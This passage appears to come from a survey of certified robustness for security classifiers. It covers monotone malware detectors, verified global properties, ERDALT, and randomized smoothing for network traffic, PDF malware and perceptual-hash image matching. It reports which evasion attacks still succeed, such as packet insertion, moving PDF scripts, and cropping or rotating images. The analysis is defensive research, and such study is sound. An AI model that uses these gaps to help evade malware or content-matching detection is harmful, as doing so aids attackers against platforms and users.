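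The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five attacks inserted up to 100 code fragments from benign apps into each malicious one. The researchers calculated the effect on the features from earlier measurements instead of building every modified app. The table gives the F1 score without an attack and the success rate of the white-box attack. The F1 score combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

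| Detector | F1 | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| Neural network with no negative weights | 13.1% | 0% |

The constraint lowered MalSets's score by almost ten points. But when attacked apps also entered the monthly training data, MalSets still scored 38.4%, while the unconstrained version scored 30.3% or 36.7%, depending on how far the attacker pushed each app.

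Part of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from malicious apps whose features all appear in some benign app. A monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found that this applies to 32% of malware if the detector uses the 10,000 features chosen for the other models, but to only 3% if it uses every string. Using more features can therefore make a monotone detector more accurate without weakening the guarantee.

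### Properties that hold for every input

The certificates in earlier sections are local, since each covers the neighbourhood of one input. Monotonicity is a global property, which holds for every pair of inputs, including malware that nobody has written yet. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to four other properties. One of these, high confidence, concerns features that an attacker can easily set to any value. If the classifier gives an input a malicious probability of at least 98%, changing such a feature must not change the verdict to benign.

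With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, 98% corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. The verdict changes at zero, so it is enough to prove that changing the feature never lowers the score by more than 3.9. The classifier can still use the feature to decide close cases, whereas a monotone classifier has to ignore any feature that the attacker can move both ways.

Chen and colleagues build the classifier from rules that each add a number to the score when their conditions hold. A solver then searches for two inputs that violate the property. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, which becomes a constraint on the next round of training.

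For example, one classifier was meant to detect websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The solver found that a site with one background process scored higher than an otherwise identical site with three. In the next round, the classifier therefore had to score the site with three processes at least as high as the site with one. This procedure can fail to find a suitable classifier, but it succeeded in all 15 published experiments.

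None of these experiments used malware files. In a test on Twitter spam accounts, a classifier with all five properties detected 81.6% of spammers at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, compared with 87.0% at 2.3% for ordinary boosted trees. Training a classifier with verified properties on this dataset typically took 29 hours instead of about a minute.

Some of the properties make evasion more expensive without preventing it. Chen and colleagues require that the spam score never rise as an account gains followers, because followers are expensive to buy. Monotonicity rules out evasion only through changes that push the score up, so a spammer who buys enough followers may still evade the classifier.

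### Every robust detector has a monotone form

Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse to the argument at the start of this section. They call a detector robust if no sequence of listed transformations can change its output from malicious to benign. The converse is that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features.

The published proof has a gap because it assumes that the listed transformations never lower a robust detector's score, while the definition of robustness requires only that they leave the verdict unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a transformation can lower a robust detector's score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the verdict.

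We can repair the argument by using the verdict as the only feature. Let v(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 otherwise. If v(P) is 1, robustness ensures that v(P′) is also 1 for every P′ the attacker can reach. If v(P) is 0, v(P′) cannot be lower. So v never falls under the listed transformations, and a classifier that flags a program when v is 1 is monotone. If the score never falls either, it can also serve as the feature.

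Every robust detector has a monotone form, so a defender who considers only monotone classifiers doesn't rule out any robust set of verdicts in principle. But computing v requires already having a robust detector, and the theorem provides no way to find one.

### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, a practical method from Gimenez and colleagues, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the first function's call count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so neither count is safe to use. But their sum doesn't change, so a monotone classifier can use it.

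ERDALT finds such combinations with a linear layer L, which computes weighted sums of the original features and passes them to a monotone network. For each known attack, the defender records the change in the features, δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P), where T is the transformation. Training penalises any negative entry in L(δ). If an attacker applies n transformations with changes δ₁ to δₙ, then

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

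When every term on the right is at least zero, no input to the monotone network falls, so the score can't fall either.

The proof requires the defender to know every possible δ and assumes there are finitely many. Histograms break this assumption, because adding the same text changes the shares by different amounts in different files. Training also penalises negative entries without ruling them out, so the defender would have to check afterwards that none remain. In the experiments, ERDALT used the EMBER features, which include histograms, and learned from 1,033 altered programs. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

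### Tests against eight attacks

Gimenez and colleagues tested the detectors with eight query-only attacks that preserve a program's behaviour. For each detector, they attacked 200 malicious programs that it had correctly flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A program counted as evading if any of the eight attacks succeeded.

The table compares the EMBER features with 40 features chosen because an attacker without the source code can't easily reduce them, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. It gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one (50% for guessing), followed by the share of the 200 programs that failed to evade detection.

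| Model | 40 chosen features | EMBER features |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 69.0%, 100% | 87.4%, 71.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2%, 100% | 92.7%, 73.5% |
| Ordinary network | 89.9%, 100% | 91.6%, 82.0% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3%, 99.0% | 97.5%, 75.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6%, 98.5% | 96.2%, 81.0% |

Only the two monotone models on the chosen features are proven robust to changes of any size, and the proof depends on the researchers' analysis of what an attacker can do. On EMBER features, monotone models were no harder to evade than ordinary ones, because attackers can lower the values of many of those features.

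With the same 40 features, the monotone constraint needed for the proof reduced the AUC by 16 points for boosted trees and 21 for the network. The random forest, which has no guarantee, was far more accurate than the certified models, and only three of the 200 programs evaded it. None evaded the ordinary network, so the test could not distinguish it from the certified models. Even with no evasions among 200 programs, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

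The next table compares defences that all start from EMBER features and learn from the same 1,033 altered programs. Feature selection keeps only the features whose values never fell in any of these programs.

| Defence | Model | AUC | Failed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Ordinary boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
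| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Ordinary boosted trees | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

ERDALT resisted about as many attacks as adversarial training but was less accurate. Its linear layer alone stopped 91% of the programs from evading and its monotone constraint alone stopped 71.5%, while the two together stopped 96%. But feature selection with an ordinary random forest resisted more attacks than ERDALT, was more accurate, and is much simpler.

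All the figures in this table are measurements. Feature selection with monotone trees would have a proof of robustness if no listed transformation could ever lower the value of a selected feature, but 1,033 examples can't establish that. The altered programs used for training apparently came from the same software package as the test attacks, so the results also show little about how these defences would handle a new kind of transformation.

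### When the attacker gains a new transformation

A certificate for a list of transformations remains true when the attacker learns a new one, but it no longer covers everything the attacker can do. For example, a detector may be certified against any number of additions to a program. An attacker who obtains the source code may be able to rewrite the program without one of its imported functions, which the certificate does not cover. If the detector's score depends heavily on that import, this single removal may be enough to evade it.

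Obfuscation can have the same effect. A packer may hide strings and imports from a detector that only reads the file, which lowers the program's feature values without changing what the program does. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their threat model and suggest running packed programs to observe their behaviour. Herzog and colleagues exclude both removal and obfuscation, although they acknowledge that attackers can use both.

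The defender can add the new transformation to the list and retrain, but each addition leaves fewer usable features. With ERDALT, a new change δ adds the requirement L(δ) ≥ 0. If the attacker can reverse the change, L(−δ) ≥ 0 must also hold, so L(δ) = 0 and the detector must ignore that difference between programs. For example, if an attacker can freely add and remove imports, every count of imports becomes useless.

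Edit-distance certificates, by contrast, cover any change to the bytes, including a removal nobody anticipated, but only up to a limited size. A defender could run both kinds of detector and flag a file if either one does. If both had certified a file as malicious, an attacker would need a transformation missing from the list and a total change larger than the certified edit distance to evade them. The pair would also flag every benign file that either detector flags.

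## What can be guaranteed for network traffic, documents and image matching?

Defenders can certify malware detectors against a limited number of edits or a list of transformations. Network traffic, PDF documents and image matching need different perturbation sets, and researchers have built certificates for all three. Most of these certificates cover a large share of the test inputs, but they leave out changes an attacker can easily make, such as sending extra packets, moving a script within a document or cropping a picture.

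### Noise on the features a sender controls

As the first section explained, Li separates the features of a network flow that the sender sets directly from those that the sender can only influence or cannot control. Li's smoothing method adds Gaussian noise only to the directly set features, so the usual smoothing theorem applies to those features alone. The certificate covers any change to them smaller than the radius, provided every other feature stays the same.

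The base classifiers are LLaMA3 and Qwen3, two large language models with eight billion parameters each. A template turns each flow's numbers into text, from which the model predicts the type of traffic. Li trained each model on one clean and two noisy copies of every flow, then certified its predictions with σ = 0.25 and 200 votes.

Li's attacker may change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 after scaling. CIC-IDS-2018, a collection of traffic from a test network, has 14 controllable features, so the required radius is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187, by the conversion in the first section. A radius of 0.05 would be too small, because it covers changes of only about 0.013 per feature when all 14 change by the same amount. The next table gives the certified accuracy at the radius each dataset requires.

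| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, connected devices | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, four noisy copies in training | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Each test used only 120 to 168 flows, so differences of a few points mean little. The HIKARI-2021 test has three equally common classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 33%.

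### Matching the training noise to the test noise

The models needed training on noisy flows before smoothing was useful. On the first two datasets, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 14% to 57% without this training and 68% to 100% with it. On RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 still abstained on 78% of flows after the standard training. Using four noisy copies of each flow instead of two raised LLaMA3's certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 4% to 76%, and Qwen3's from 10% to 69%. The same change lowered LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

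On CIC-IDS-2018, the choice of which features to add noise to mattered less than using the same choice in training and testing. When Li trained LLaMA3 with noise on the controllable features but added noise to all features at test time, certified accuracy fell from 76% to 4%. Most of that drop came from the mismatch, because a model trained with noise on all features reached 57%. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 reached 99% with noise on all features in both training and testing, compared with 82% with noise on only the controllable features.

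Li also took the models trained with noise on all features and certified them with noise on only some. Across the three datasets, average certified accuracy was 70.0% with noise on the controllable features and 72.0% with noise on random sets of the same size. Choosing the controllable features therefore doesn't make flows easier to certify in general, but it determines which changes the certificate covers. A certificate for a random set may leave out the port, which an attacker can change at will.

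A language model may not be necessary either. XGBoost, a much smaller classifier made of decision trees, reached 74% on RT-IoT2022 at radius 0.05 without training on noise.

### Flags, ports and side effects

Some changes that an attacker can easily make are too large for these certificates to cover. TCP flags are markers that, for example, open or close a connection. Li codes them as 0 or 1, so flipping one changes the record by a distance of 1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 votes, no certified radius can exceed 0.456. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker who stays within the radius can't flip one. But a real sender can flip a flag, and then the certificate no longer applies.

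More noise can increase the certified radius. With σ = 1, Qwen3 reached a radius of 1.83 on at least half of the HIKARI-2021 flows, enough to cover three flipped flags. LLaMA3's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, slightly too small to cover one flipped flag.

A limit of 0.05 also poorly describes how a sender can change ports. If port numbers from 0 to 65,535 are scaled to between 0 and 1, moving from port 80 to port 8080 is a change of 0.12, although the sender may need to edit only one line of configuration.

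Fixing the indirectly controlled features can also leave the certificate unable to cover edits the sender can make. Suppose the sender and the server each send ten packets in one second, and the sender then adds five more. The flow now has 25 packets, so either its rate rises from 20 to 25 packets per second or it lasts longer. If the record includes both rate and duration, and the certificate holds both fixed, the certified set contains no real flow with the extra packets. The theorem is still correct, but it does not cover this edit.

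Li leaves out the indirect features because an attacker can't set them precisely, but they still change as side effects of other edits. A defender can cover limited side effects by adding noise to every feature. In Li's tests with four noisy copies, this lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by 6 to 18 points on CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022. On HIKARI-2021, it raised LLaMA3's result by 11 points and lowered Qwen3's by one.

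### Shaping the noise to the classifier

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, chose the noise according to the classifier instead of the attacker. One traffic feature may vary widely without affecting the label, while a small change to another flips it. Their simpler version multiplies the Gaussian noise on each feature i by a learned weight wᵢ. If p is the winning class's share of the vote, the certificate covers every change δ with

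√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p).

A change to feature i alone is then safe up to wᵢΦ⁻¹(p). The method learns the weights by moving noisy copies of the training flows towards the decision boundary.

Wang and colleagues report the average of these limits over all features. With 10,000 votes, shaping the noise raised the average from 0.34 to 0.41 for botnet traffic, and from 0.11 to 0.13 for attempts to guess FTP passwords. A higher average doesn't necessarily mean better protection. For example, if equal noise gives two features limits of 0.3 each and shaped noise gives them limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the guarantee against an attacker who controls only the first feature falls from 0.3 to 0.1. These averages also can't be compared with Li's radii, which limit the whole change.

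Kitsune is an anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic, and Wang and colleagues certified only inputs that it accepts as benign. Such a certificate shows that a small change to harmless traffic won't cause a false alarm, but not that malicious traffic will stay flagged.

A second version of the method allows non-Gaussian noise and has larger reported averages, including 0.51 for botnet traffic. Its theorem doesn't cover the classifier a defender would run. In the proof, the altered flow has a different noise distribution from the original, and the difference depends on the attacker's change. The defender doesn't know that change and has to use the same distribution for every flow.

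A case with one feature shows how this can fail. Suppose the noise has the cumulative distribution F(t) = ½(1 + t/√(1 + t²)), which meets the method's conditions, and the classifier errs only on values between 2.42 and 3.58 above the original. About 98.1% of noisy copies of the original get the right label, so the formula gives a radius of about 3.5. But a change of 3 puts 50.2% of noisy copies in the error range, which flips the vote. The simpler version avoids this because its noise is the same for both flows.

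*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that a label-only attack still had a high success rate against BARS on eight test datasets. The attack changes the traffic itself, for example by inserting packets, and these changes move the features outside the certified region. The paper suggests certifying robustness to a given number of inserted packets instead.

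*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a certificate of this kind that covers padded packets, delays and inserted dummy packets together. Across six traffic classifiers and two datasets, Yan and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than those from ordinary smoothing, BARS and the random-deletion method for files. Random deletion alone is hard to apply to short flows because, by the formula for files, covering six inserted packets requires a deletion rate of about 90%, which leaves about five packets of a 50-packet flow.

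### Adding and deleting parts of a PDF

A PDF file is a tree of objects. The branches below its root hold things such as the pages, the metadata and actions that run when the file opens. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance between two files by counting the top-level branches that differ. Adding a thousand harmless pages to a malicious file counts as a distance of 1, because all the pages go into the same branch.

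The classifier is a small neural network that checks whether a file contains each of 3,514 possible paths through the tree. The pages branch accounts for 1,195 of these paths, so insertions into that branch alone can produce up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ different feature vectors. To cover them all at once, the verifier gives every missing path in the branch a range from 0 to 1 and applies a refined form of bound propagation to the network. If the malicious score stays higher than the benign score over the whole range, no insertion into that branch can change the verdict. The verifier repeats this for all 42 branches and needs no random sampling.

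Chen and colleagues also train with these bounds by adding the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss. The next table shows, for each kind of change, the share of malicious test files with a certificate. All five models had clean accuracy above 99%.

| Model | False alarms | Insert in one branch | Delete from one branch | Delete from two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
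| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 0% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Certified training, one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Certified training, one branch and insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% |

Like the monotone detectors in the previous section, the monotone trees resist any insertion but few deletions. Certified training covers both insertions and deletions, but it produces more false alarms. Of the 2,698 benign test files, the ordinary network flagged about two, the first certified network about 15 and the second about 51.

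Results for the adversarially trained network show that an attack test can overstate robustness. When a gradient attack was limited to insertions in one branch, the network still classified 84.6% of malicious files correctly. When the attack could insert anywhere, that figure rose to 94.7%, even though every change allowed in the first test was also allowed in the second. The second test therefore missed many errors. The verifier could not certify any file against either kind of change.

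A classifier certified against each of two changes separately may still fail when both are made together. It may flag a file after any insertion in one branch, and after any deletion from one branch, yet classify the file as benign after an insertion and a deletion together. An attacker can make both changes by moving a malicious script from one trigger to another.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who were not limited to the certified changes. One attack used the classifier's scores to choose among random edits and ran each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still worked. It got all 495 test files past the first certified network, but had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. An attack that moved the exploit and deleted other objects defeated the monotone trees with at most ten feature changes. After three weeks, a combined attack had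 got 56% of the files past the second certified network.

An attacker can also start from a benign PDF and insert malicious code. The certificates don't cover this attack, because they apply only to changes to files that are already malicious. The first certified network detected none of 250 such files, the monotone trees 48.8% and the second certified network 50.8%.

### Matching images by their hashes

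Online platforms recognise copies of known images using perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change little when someone resizes or compresses an image. A platform compares the hash of an uploaded image with the stored hash of a known image and reports a match if, say, at most 20% of the bits differ. An attacker who wants to repost a banned image alters it until the platform no longer reports a match.

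In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to this comparison. They add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 to both images, compare the hashes, repeat this 5,000 times and take the majority answer. They also "harden" each reference image before it is published by adding a small perturbation chosen to make later matches more stable. This perturbation can change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

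Sun and colleagues call their certificate "query-only" because it assumes that the attacker can alter the query, which is the image submitted for matching, but not the stored reference. The term doesn't mean that the attacker has only query access, and the certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the threshold and the defence, as long as the noise is fresh.

The proof joins the reference r and the query q into one vector. A change δ to the query changes this vector by (0, δ), which has the same norm as δ. The usual smoothing formula therefore gives the radius for the query.

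For seven of the eight hashes tested, the average certified radius was 0.2993, the largest that 5,000 unanimous votes can certify at this noise level. Every hash had a certified match at radius 0.2 for all 300 image pairs. Two of the hashes came from CertPHash, an earlier method that trains a hash function so that a verifier can certify it without sampling. CertPHash's own certificates for these two hashes had average radii of 0.297 and 0.128.

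A radius of 0.3 is tiny for these images, which have 512 × 512 pixels and 786,432 colour values. It allows for changing about 5,800 of those values, or 0.7%, by one step out of 255 each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value has a typical length of 8.9, about 30 times the radius.

The tested attacks made much larger changes, with lengths of up to 40, 90 and 180. Spread evenly over the image, changes of these lengths would alter each value by about 12, 26 and 52 steps. The table gives the average success rate over the eight hashes.

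| Attack and maximum length | No defence | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| White-box, 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| White-box, 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Query-only access, 40 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Query-only access, 90 | 17.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Query-only access, 180 | 33.5% | 31.1% | 3.9% |

The attacker with query access estimated gradients from the similarity scores, with a limit of 1,500 queries. Each estimate used 32 directions, which required about 64 queries, so the attacker could take only about 23 steps. Sun and colleagues didn't test random search or label-only attacks, which often need fewer queries. The low success rates in the last three rows are therefore weak evidence of how well a more efficient attacker would do.

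The averages also include one hash, C-PDQ, that matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so a certificate that its answer will stay "match" is useless. Four of the other hashes produced no false matches in 2,000 pairs, but their true false-match rate could be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, an upload compared with a million references would produce about 1,500 false matches.

Hardening is possible only if the platform can alter an image before anyone else has a copy. Banned images have often circulated before a platform adds them to its database, and in those cases the platform can use only smoothing. For NeuralHash, smoothing alone certified only 51.3% of pairs at radius 0.2, compared with 100% after hardening. Hardening can also change the image visibly, especially with the hashes that need the strongest hardening.

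Each smoothed comparison takes thousands of hash calculations, so a large platform would probably use an ordinary hash first to find a few likely references. The certificate doesn't cover that first step, and an attacker's image that evades it never reaches the smoothed comparison.

The certificate also doesn't cover cropping or rotation, and the defence made some hashes more vulnerable to them. With SSCD, a hash designed to detect copied images, cropping each side to 90% of its length defeated 2.0% of matches before the defence and 79.3% after it. Rotating the image by two degrees defeated 1.3% before and 69.0% after. Anyone with a basic photo editor can make these changes without sending any test queries.
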